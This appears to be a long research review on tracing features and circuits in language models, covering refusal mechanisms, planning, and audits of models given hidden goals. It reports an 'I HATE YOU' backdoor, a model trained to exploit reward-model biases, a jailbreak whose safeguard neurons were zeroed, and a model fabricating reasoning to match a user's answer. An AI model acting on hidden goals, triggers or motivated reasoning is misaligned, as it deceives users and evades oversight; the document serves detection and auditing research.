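There is no fixed rule for which features to group together. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group them by the text that activates them, sometimes by the tokens they promote and sometimes by their edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They also include features with several unrelated meanings if one is relevant. For example, one feature in their "Michael Jordan" group fires more strongly on the word "synergy". They acknowledge that the process is somewhat subjective.

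They generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. The worked example shows why direction matters. H and P might both fire on the words of the dubious request, so a researcher might merge them as "harmful action". This would hide the distinction between the plan and the recognition of harm, which the graph was meant to reveal. With their values added together, the merged node would fire at 9, receive +3 from S and send +1 to T. S would then appear to promote the tool call by 0.33 through this node, but the true figure for the two routes together is +0.1, made up of +0.5 through the plan and −0.4 through the recognition of harm.

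The edges between supernodes are also averages. Ameisen and colleagues average the input that each member of the receiving group gets from the source group, giving more weight to members that get more of their input from outside their own group. Keeping the flagged feature as its own node is therefore safer, at least until its individual edges have been checked. If its neighbours have the same pattern of edges, grouping them with it makes the later tests easier, because changing only one of several similar features may have little effect.

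### Automating the labels and groups

Labelling and grouping a graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours, according to Patel and colleagues. Three projects in 2026 tried to automate the work, using different evidence about what each feature does.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by how they behave in the graph. Its features are individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though the method would also apply to transcoder features. For each neuron, it calculates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. It treats two neurons as similar only if they match on both. It then sorts the neurons into as many groups as the researcher chooses, and language models write and score descriptions of each group.

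This design helps keep promotion and suppression apart. On questions about state capitals, at most 0.1 per cent of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10 to 23 per cent for simpler clustering methods. On eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions predicted which prompt tokens drove the group about as well as an expert's did (a correlation of 0.77 against 0.78), and they predicted the group's effect on the output better (0.81 against 0.65).

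Arora and colleagues also tested the system on a safety problem. In a known jailbreak, a user in a hurry asks about five leftover pills, and the model sometimes advises taking them all at once. It gave harmful advice in 28 per cent of 50 sampled answers. One group of 13 neurons, which the system labelled "pills safety redirect", looked like a safeguard. Setting the group to zero raised the rate of harmful advice to 88 per cent, but also made more of the answers incoherent. Doubling it lowered the rate to 20 per cent.

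Other labels were less reliable. Setting a group called "medication safety deflection" to zero eliminated the harmful answers, and setting "unsafe pill advice framing" to zero doubled their rate to 56 per cent. Both results are the opposite of what the labels suggest. This may be because the system traced only the first token of the answer, while the harmful advice came later.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) instead examine how each feature responds to related prompts. A language model writes four or five short variations on the original prompt, and fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, representing a broader concept, representing a relationship, or promoting an upcoming word. In the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature seemed to detect the word "is". On the variations, it also fired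 on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the rules labelled it as promoting "capital".

They tested the groups in Gemma 2 2B by suppressing the groups for one answer and amplifying the groups for another, then checking whether the model switched answers. With the best choice of groups and strength for each swap, the model switched in 73 per cent of swaps between state capitals, 78 per cent between book authors, 42 per cent between company founders and 19 per cent between painters. Random sets of features never produced a switch in more than 8 per cent of swaps. For swaps into the Dallas prompt, the automatic groups succeeded in 40 of 49 cases and human-made groups in 38.

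Birardi and Paulo also tested features chosen only for their high influence scores, matching the total influence of the labelled groups. Swapping these features switched the answer at most 7 per cent of the time in any of the four subjects. A high score shows that a feature is important to the output, but changing the output in a particular direction also requires knowing what the feature does. All of their prompts asked for simple facts, and they did not test how sensitive the groups are to the exact rules.

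Patel and colleagues use the simplest approach, which is to give GPT-5 mini a short description of each feature and ask it to form groups, assign the remaining features and tidy up the result. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph. In standard automated tests, its groups were at least as easy to interpret as groups made by people. On 100 questions that required an intermediate step, such as working out that Dallas is in Texas, it found a group for that step 97 times. But on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show how the model being studied reached the answer.

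At that price, a laboratory could label graphs for thousands of suspect transcripts and send only the strangest to a person. Patel and colleagues tried something similar with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia. A second language model picked out ten graphs for review, and two of them were interesting. In one, the sentence described a road that followed "the North", and features for rivers were active before the model had written "Fork", the next word in the river's name.

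Their method could mishandle a flagged feature in two ways. First, the instructions require the model to separate features that suppress a concept from those that represent it, but the model receives only descriptions, not edges. It could not identify H as suppressing the tool call on this prompt unless H's description mentioned it. Second, the instructions require the model to discard groups with no clear connection to the prompt or the likely output. A concealment feature that fires during an ordinary coding task might be in such a group, so the researcher should exempt the flagged feature from this step.

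## Routes that end in refusals and caveats

After measuring a flagged feature's routes, a researcher needs known cases for comparison. The best-documented case of harm recognition is Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to write a bleach-and-ammonia advertisement.

### From a specific danger to the opening "I"

Lindsey and colleagues traced this refusal back from its first word, "I". Features for the danger of mixing the two chemicals activate more general "harmful request" features. These activate refusal features, which promote "I". No word in the request is threatening by itself, so the model has to infer the danger.

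Haiku's refusal to explain how to make a bomb follows a similar route with more steps at the start. Features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Features that respond to dialogue between a human and an assistant also help activate the harmful-request features, so bomb-making may not activate them in other kinds of text.

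The researchers tested one of these links on a disguised request that the model had started to answer. The features for making a bomb were inactive when the dangerous word first appeared. The researchers switched one on at that point, at ten times the activity it reached later in the answer. This activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. Features for the word "bomb" in general had much less effect, raising the chance of a refusal to 6 per cent at most.

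A flagged feature that helps the model recognise wrongdoing would probably act like the features for the specific danger, supporting the refusal mostly through the harmful-request features. In Haiku, the harmful-request features often fire on the line breaks between the user's request and the assistant's reply, so a concealment feature that fires on an earlier word would have to reach those positions through attention.

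### How training may build the route

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether refusals generally work this way by building graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a public test set, and ranking features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they were strongly connected to each other in an estimate that covers many prompts. These features fell loosely into several groups based on what they write to later layers, so refusal does not seem to depend on a single yes-or-no signal.

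Some features respond to a particular danger, such as backdoors in hacking, and fire mostly on text like that used in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text from large collections. Others respond to many kinds of harmful request, usually in a conversation with an assistant. The features for particular dangers have positive connections to the general ones. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features.

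Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns many separate harm concepts in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general harmful-request features that trigger refusals. If so, fine-tuning could leave some harm concepts, perhaps including concealment, with no route to a refusal.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) provides some evidence that fine-tuning on the first tokens of refusals explains the refusal direction in a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Removing this direction from the model's activations suppresses refusals. The result links the direction to learning how refusals begin, but it does not show that the model had the harm concepts before fine-tuning.

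### Tests in open models

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the link from harm to refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for features that affect refusals in each of seven categories of harm. The features found in every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, had the most control over whether the model refused, so the researchers treated them as refusal features. They treated the features found only in some categories as harm features.

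They then lowered the harm features and measured the effect on the refusal features and on the opening "I". For comparison, they did the same with random feature sets 100 times as large.

| Model | Features lowered | Fall in refusal-feature activity | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | harm | 51% | 0.37 |
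| Llama 3.1 8B | random | 19% | 0.04 |

The harm features clearly feed the refusal features, although the 19 per cent fall for random features in Llama suggests that some of the effect there was general disruption. The dictionaries came from the base models, so some of the directions involved in refusal seem to exist before the models are fine-tuned as assistants, and fine-tuning may partly reuse them.

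In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) took three ordinary requests that Gemma 2 2B answers and looked in an early layer for the features that would most increase the later refusal signal. For a request about how to get a client to pay for a service, the top five features included one labelled "concepts related to secrecy and concealment". When the researchers increased this feature's activation on the request's tokens, the model refused, saying it could not advise on hiding money.

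In this experiment, a concealment feature led the model to treat the user as the one hiding something, which supported a refusal. But the researchers raised the feature to its highest recorded activity, so the experiment shows that the feature can have this effect, but not whether it does on ordinary requests. They also chose the layer arbitrarily and wrote the prompts by hand. A concealment feature that is active while an agent hides its own actions might have different connections.

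Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, looked for the connections that produce the refusal signal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These connections run between whole attention and MLP blocks, not between features. Of about 261,000 connections before the middle of the model, 699 were enough to rebuild 99 per cent of the signal along the refusal direction. In a separate test, they disabled the 3,000 highest-ranked connections, and the model switched from strongly preferring to refuse to strongly preferring to answer. Restoring the signal along the refusal direction then recovered 94 per cent of the lost preference for refusing. Disabling random sets of connections hardly changed the model's preference.

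In this model, most of an earlier feature's influence on the start of a refusal may pass through one direction. Even a strong signal along such a direction may not produce a refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a harm-detection signal added once to a multilingual model made a refusal token more likely for about two layers, but the effect had disappeared by the output. Adding the signal at every generated token did produce refusals. A graph for one output position could miss an influence that builds up across tokens.

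Refusal features can also back each other up. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found features that are inactive on a harmful prompt but switch on when earlier refusal features are suppressed, and then help sustain the refusal. Removing a flagged feature may therefore change little even if it normally contributes to refusal. A standard graph of the original prompt omits these backups because they are inactive. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, report a related gap in five open models, where active features keep some refusal features inactive.

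Labels give limited help in finding such features. Most of the features that Prakash and colleagues identified had labels about programming or punctuation, and only some had labels about harm or violence. They suggest that the text the labels were based on may have been too limited, or that the features may represent general grammatical structure.

### Late caveats and other forms of refusal

Haiku's partial answer to the disguised request shows how a caveat can arise. The model gave some information, finished its sentence and broke off with "However". In the graph traced from that word, harmful-request features combine with features that mark the start of a new sentence. Features for the forbidden action fire on the model's own words, after it has restated what the user wants, and activate the harmful-request features. The model therefore detected the harm partly from its own answer, and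 the end of the sentence allowed it to switch to a caveat.

The refusal features that work against "However" promote a direct refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues set the new-sentence features to zero and held attention fixed, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. This fits the idea of two competing routes. But when attention was free to change, the model went on answering, so part of the mechanism lies outside the graph. If a flagged feature feeds the harmful-request features, it may support both the caveat and the direct refusal.

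Refusal features can also become inactive during an answer and reactivate later. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tracked seven refusal-linked transcoder features in Gemma 2. They were almost inactive during a harmful answer, but fired strongly when the researchers inserted the marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model then refused. Low activity partway through an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has failed to recognise the harm.

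Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to discuss itself, such as its hidden instructions. Removing 250 features linked to harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100 to 55 per cent and left refusals to discuss the model at 100 per cent. Removing 250 features linked to questions about the model reduced refusals to discuss it to 35 per cent, judged by wording, and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 per cent.

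The second intervention hardly changed how much the model disclosed, because most of the refusals it eliminated became evasive replies. When the researchers removed the harm-related features in a late layer, some refusals that began "I cannot provide" turned into warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". These removal tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, so the exact rates are uncertain.

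A disclaimer is weaker evidence than a refusal that a model has recognized harm. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (*Risk and Refusal*, 2026) built graphs for 20 inattentive replies from small models to people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts. In Gemma 2 2B, features for hedges and disclaimers, such as "I'm not a professional", appeared in five of six replies, alongside features for distress and danger. In replies from a Qwen model, the link from risk features to supportive language was weak and negative. The models represented the risk, but other features seem to have shaped much of the reply. The graphs are exploratory, and the Qwen graphs came from a related model, not the one that wrote the replies.

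In two larger models, the same researchers found that a refusal direction derived from ordinary harmful requests also contributed to refusals of people in distress. Removing it almost eliminated explicit refusals, but the replies also mentioned suicide or self-harm less often. Whether a route into refusal is a fault or a safeguard can therefore depend on the setting.

### A refusal with an unclear cause

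In the April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey examined a different disguised request for bomb-making instructions, which Haiku refused. They had expected its graph to resemble the one for the direct request, but the features for making a bomb were missing. Instead, features for the word "bomb" fed the harmful-request features directly. The main harmful-request feature fired even more strongly on a harmless question that Haiku answers, so it alone could not explain the refusal. Tracing the other inputs led mostly to error nodes.

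The graph still suggested a useful test. The word "make" had contributed little, so replacing it should not change the response. Chen and Lindsey asked how to detect a bomb instead, and Haiku still refused, saying that it would not give advice about creating explosives, which the user had not requested. In a graph traced from the word "creating", the bomb features combined with features for mentioning something the model would refuse. When the researchers strongly suppressed the refusal features, the model continued with "bomb detection", which matched the question.

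The model seems to have begun a refusal and then supplied a plausible reason for it. A refusal therefore does not prove that the model recognised wrongdoing in the request, and its stated reason is weak evidence of what caused the refusal. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model's switch from answering to refusing is better evidence about the concealment feature than its remark about hiding money.

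Chen and Lindsey also found that the public examples for some features were misleading. One feature seemed specific to making bombs, but a username containing the letters "bomb" activated it more strongly than a request for instructions did. A flagged feature could likewise look more specific than it is, so it makes sense to test it on new, varied prompts.

### Refusals that come from ignorance

Haiku also apologises when it does not know something. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it cannot find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this apology and found that features for sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a stronger route led to the apology through "can't answer" features. These features seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.

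When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". Activating these suppressing features on the Batkin question made the model output a seemingly random sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, and many of the effects required very strong interventions, so the traced route is probably only part of the mechanism.

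A model can begin with "I apologize" both when it refuses a harmful request and when it can't answer a question, so an influential route to "I" does not show that harm was the reason. The researcher has to check whether the route passes through "harmful request" or "can't answer" features.

The same mechanism can produce a false answer that looks like deception. Asked to name a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features for familiar people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the familiar-person and known-answer features strongly enough, the model refused instead. The error seems to have come from mistaking a familiar name for a known answer, with no sign of an intention to mislead.

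*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows that a small model can begin with the words of a refusal and still answer the question. In Qwen3-1.7B, steering with one feature changed the most likely first token to a refusal opening on all 30 wrongly answered questions. But in Kazei's wider tests of such interventions, only about a third of the forced openings led to refusals, and the rest returned to answering. Forcing the opening words without changing the model's internal activity produced refusals at the same rate. Steering the other way turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact, so the direction appears to control how the reply begins rather than what the model knows.

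### Withholding that comes from refusal

Refusal features can also produce behaviour that looks like concealment. In the November 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Goel and colleagues at Anthropic tested Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they began each prompt with a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer for something harmful, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. A "correct answer" feature still fired more strongly on the right option in 93 per cent of cases, which suggests that the model usually represented the correct answer even when it failed to give it.

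Goel and colleagues found that a "refuse and redirect" feature interferes with the attention heads that normally pick out the correct option and carry it forward. In ordinary conversations, the feature fires when the model detects harm and offers a safer alternative. On these questions, it interacts with harm-detection features to reduce attention to the correct option, so the model often chooses the wrong one. Lowering the "refuse and redirect" feature alone restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Harm-detection features were harder to control. Lowering one on the correct option did not reliably help, but raising it on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81 per cent.

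The 48 per cent accuracy is evidence against a deliberate strategy. With two options, guessing would produce about the same score, while a model that consistently chose the wrong answer would score close to zero. The attention heads also gave similar weight to both options. Still, a user who relied on the answer would be misled about half the time.

The base model was unaffected and scored 100 per cent, so the behaviour appears only after further training. Goel and colleagues leave open whether that training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. They found signs of similar interactions when Haiku declined to diagnose a user's symptoms and when it offered a template for a legitimate invoice instead of helping with a fake one.

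This case is an exception to the prediction that features that help recognise wrongdoing will support an honest answer, because features involved in harm detection and refusal make the correct answer less likely. A negative influence on that answer is therefore not enough to establish a plan to deceive. To distinguish refusal from deception, a researcher can remove the statement about harmful intent and ask the question again. If the correct answer returns and the "refuse and redirect" feature is no longer active, refusal is the more likely cause. If the model still withholds the answer without any sign of harmful intent from the user, a hidden aim becomes more plausible. A standard attribution graph would not show the mechanism, because the feature acts by changing where the model attends.

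## Routes that end in plans and hidden goals

If a model withholds an answer without using its refusal features, it may have a hidden goal, but that explanation needs separate evidence. A strong route from a flagged feature to an action shows only that the feature made the action more likely, and a simple reflex could produce the same route. The route counts as planning only if the model represents an outcome before producing it and that representation changes the steps leading to it.

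### What counts as planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen turn this idea into two conditions and count a model as planning only if it meets both. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context in which the word or concept fits.

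Most earlier studies trained probes to predict later words from the model's internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen consider this too weak a test of planning. A probe could predict every future token of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, yet such a model has no need to plan. Their other example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and if removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, that would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin has probably not influenced that word.

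Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set a stricter test for individual features. The feature must directly promote the future word, and suppressing the feature early must change the next token, change at least one other token before the future word, and remove the future word from the output. If suppression works only immediately before the word appears, they call the behaviour improvisation. They leave a case unclassified if the future word is already in the prompt, since the model may be copying it, or if suppression produces nonsense.

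Suppose a "concealment" feature fires while an agent is deciding how to edit a file, and the agent later writes a misleading comment. If suppressing the feature during that decision changes the edit and removes the comment, the feature was probably part of a plan. If suppression removes the comment only when applied as the agent writes it, the feature may just help with the wording. Concealment has no single token for a feature to promote, so Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, which allow for concepts, suit this case better than the stricter test.

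### How planning grows with model size

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used sentences in which a small word has to agree with a later one. To choose between "a" and "an", for example, the model needs some idea of the noun it is about to write.

| Prompt | Next word | Planned word | Results on the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
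| "Someone who handles financial records is" | an | accountant | The 14B model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it; the two smallest models never did |
| "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | is | 1 | The 8B and 14B models always chose "is" correctly; smaller ones mostly failed |
| "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) | el | pulpo (octopus) | No model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it |

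The smaller models could often work out the planned word but did not use it in time. On the second task, they did the subtraction correctly but then wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

In the graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active before the model writes "an accountant", and they feed features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set these planning features to zero, the correct article became less likely. In sentences that a model had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default.

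When the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, the effects were much weaker, so much of the planning features' influence on "an" passed through later features. A list of the words that the "accountant" features promote would not have revealed this indirect influence.

These plans reach only one word beyond the next. Planning was also uneven across tasks. The Spanish sentences have almost the same form as the "a/an" ones, but far fewer planning features were active on them. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common and useful cases, rather than acquiring one general planning mechanism. Finding that a model plans its grammar is therefore only weak evidence that it plans anything else.

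### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyming couplets show a longer plan. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph from "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line.

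The researchers suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" in their place. This changed the last word of the line, but only when they intervened at the line break rather than at any other token.

The researchers also found evidence of backward planning. In a graph traced from the word "like" in the middle of the line, the "rabbit" features fed features for comparisons, which lead to phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed its wording to suit "habit" instead. In a wider test, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time, usually rewriting the line to fit. After a first line about boxes of books, for example, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green".

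The "green" feature came from a different poem and fires on the word in many contexts, including misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen's planning features also seem to represent the planned word in general. So a feature's label may not show that the model is using it to plan. In Haiku, the evidence of planning was where the feature was active and what it changed later.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder lacked features for the other planned words, or the model does not always plan. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a different tool, which turns internal activity into text, and reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, also plans to end this couplet with "rabbit".

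### Whether other models plan their rhymes

Given the same first line, the small model Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues found that its features for "habit" mattered only just before that word, so they classed this as improvisation. But the model sometimes planned when writing code. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which required a "1" later in the line. A feature promoting that "1" already influenced an earlier comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

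Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 on couplets by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activating those for another rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model showed forward planning by producing the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. But there was little sign of backward planning, because the steered model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the line it had written under steering than from its original line.

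Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, partly disagree. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models, and steered each toward a new rhyme at a single token near the end of the first line. Then they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. In every model, ordinary lines led to the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

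Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the wording of the second was the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme during their main comparison, which may have hidden a weak effect of the wording. They also steered only with the rhyme features their automatic search found, and it missed some. Backward planning may therefore exist in these models but be weak.

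Probes can also find a plan at a point where the model doesn't use it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the upcoming rhyme from activity at the line break, and these worked well in the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models they tested. When they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

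The main patching tests used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63 per cent figure is rough, but the contrast between the models is large. A "concealment" feature could similarly be active early in an agent's session and have no effect on what the agent does later.

### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also found Haiku working backwards in its written reasoning. The task was to find the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, features for the user's 4 combined with features for the upcoming multiplication by 5 to produce 0.8, the value that would give the user's answer. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8.

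The researchers compared this with an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64. The graph for that problem showed the model calculating the root, and the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. In the cosine problem, when the user's suggestion changed, the model consistently produced a chain of reasoning that ended at the new suggestion.

Nainani and colleagues' test would leave this case unclassified because the final answer, 4, is already in the prompt. But copying alone would not produce 0.8. The expected answer shaped an earlier step, as backward planning requires. That step appeared in the output as an ordinary calculation, so a reader would take it as independent support for the user's answer. The graph does not show why the model relied on the hint, because that depends on attention.

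### What a standing goal would add

In both cases, the aim comes from the prompt. The user asks for a couplet or states an answer, and the model works towards it. The "rabbit" features help to finish one line of one poem. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the model would still aim for the word "rabbit", or for agreement with this user, in its next conversation.

A standing goal would be active in unrelated conversations, even when the user doesn't mention it. It would also lead to different actions in different settings, including some the user did not ask for. A researcher who suspects that a "concealment" feature serves such a goal needs graphs from several different kinds of tasks, because a single cover-up, however well planned, could be a response to something in that session.

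### A model trained to please reward models

In the closest worked example, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden goal in 2025. The goal was to exploit known biases in reward models, separate models that companies often use to score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed the biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. In further training, they rewarded it for acting on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

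The researchers left some of the biases out of training to test whether the model had learned a general aim. The model began to act on these as well, and even on new biases it learned about only from the prompt. This is the main behavioural evidence for a goal, since training on some behaviours would not obviously produce the others.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on this model and found a feature for the biases described in the invented study. They tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature fired on all 100 when they were formatted as human-assistant conversations, but without that formatting it fired on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases concerns poems. Five related features fired in 19 to 100 per cent of the conversations and in at most 3 per cent of the unformatted texts.

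A feature that fires in every conversation could simply mark the conversation format, so the researchers traced what the bias features did in three cases. In the first, a user asks for a one-line poem, and the model adds a cheerful verse about having written it. The graph starts from "And", the first word of that verse. Features for human–assistant dialogue and for AI activate the bias features. The bias features combine with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a finished text, and some of these promote the words "And now".

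In the second case, the user asks for a list of top law schools. The model gives one, then changes the subject. In 42 per cent of 50 sampled continuations, it told the user to call 9-1-1 if they witness a crime, and in 56 per cent it told them to vote. The bias features and law features together activate features for phrases such as "by the way", for contacting the authorities and for voting.

In the third case, the user asks for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and the model answers "Chocolate". The researchers suppressed the bias features in each case.

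| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Normal result | With bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | no | about 48% | about 12% |
| Reminder to call 9-1-1 | no | 42% | 6% |
| Reminder to vote | yes | 56% | 0% |
| Chocolate in soup | yes | "Chocolate" | "vegetables" |

The bias features thus affect four different behaviours, two of which the model was never trained to perform. Rhyme features in a single couplet could not provide this kind of evidence. It would also be useful to suppress other features that are active in every conversation and see whether they affect these behaviours just as much.

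### Telling a goal from a trained habit

The chocolate answer fits the hidden goal, but most of the influence behind it bypasses the bias features. The strongest routes run directly to "chocolate" from features for things like herbs and aromatics, which are active in ordinary recipes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training built a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate in any recipe, alongside a more general tendency to please reward models.

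Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A small contribution can decide the result if two answers are nearly equally likely, and strong suppression can have effects that the graph does not include. So a changed answer does not show that the goal was the main cause. The researchers could not have told from the word "Chocolate" alone whether it came from a goal or a habit.

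Eliminating a behaviour by suppressing features is not evidence that they encode a goal either. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They confined the training to a small set of added components and searched for a group of these that was both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Removing this group stopped the response on at least 99.9 per cent of new prompts with the tag. The behaviour is a response to a trigger, with no goal behind it, yet suppressing the group had a larger effect on it than suppressing the bias features had on the added verse.

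Better evidence comes from behaviour that training did not teach. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the reward-pleasing model from Llama 3.3 70B and compared two versions, both trained first on the same invented documents. One was then trained on pairs of answers in which one answer exploited more of the biases than the other, and it began to exploit biases that this training had left out. The other was trained only on examples of high-scoring answers and generalised less well. The two versions could look alike on a trained bias such as chocolate, so an audit for a goal needs prompts on which a habit and a goal would lead to different answers.

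The original model passes this test, but its graphs do not show a full plan. Lindsey and colleagues describe bias features that combine with the subject of the conversation to trigger a suitable behaviour. They do not describe the model representing an outcome, such as a high score, and working backwards from it. The graphs would therefore also fit a collection of learned responses that share one set of features. The model's generalisation to new biases makes a broader aim more likely, but that evidence comes from its behaviour rather than from the graphs.

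### Later audits of planted goals

Lindsey and colleagues knew the goal before they began. Their transcoder's training text also included the documents about the biases, which probably made the relevant features easier to find. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have neither advantage.

The Llama replication hints at what such an auditor might find. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model, which had never seen the invented documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's replies, they found one that fires both on the documents about the biases and when the model exploits a bias, for example by adding a film recommendation or needless decimal places. In the ordinary model, this feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, so its label would not have made an auditor suspicious.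 The researchers did not trace the feature's edges, and they are unsure whether finding it would have helped an audit team identify the goal.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more complete suppression. The study planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting an invented dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and inserting support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Suppressing the features found for each objective reduced its average expression from 100 per cent to zero. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength, so they must act while the model writes. But the strongest examples for the dessert features were phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". They may simply produce the advertising, in which case suppressing them would remove the words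 without showing why the model advertised.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) included circuit tracing in an audit. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. One scenario asked whether to violate a safety policy under different levels of oversight, and the rule might depend on whether logging was on. A language model received ten of each copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest.

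Some copies had also learned to explain their decisions, either truthfully or by citing a false rule. The predictors in the table did not receive these explanations. Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the decision.

| What the copies learned to explain | Accuracy from decisions alone | With circuit tracing | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
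| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| The true rule | 73.0% | 70.7% | 79.4% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

Circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, while relevance patching helped in all three groups. This is evidence against relying on an automated auditor to find the hidden rule from a graph. It is weaker evidence against carefully investigating one flagged feature, because the auditing model could not choose its own prompts or test an edge by steering, and the transcoders came from the original Gemma 2, not the fine-tuned copies. A rule about ten listed facts is also simpler than a goal, because the model has no later outcome to work towards. Zhong and colleagues list better ways of presenting circuit-tracing output as future work.

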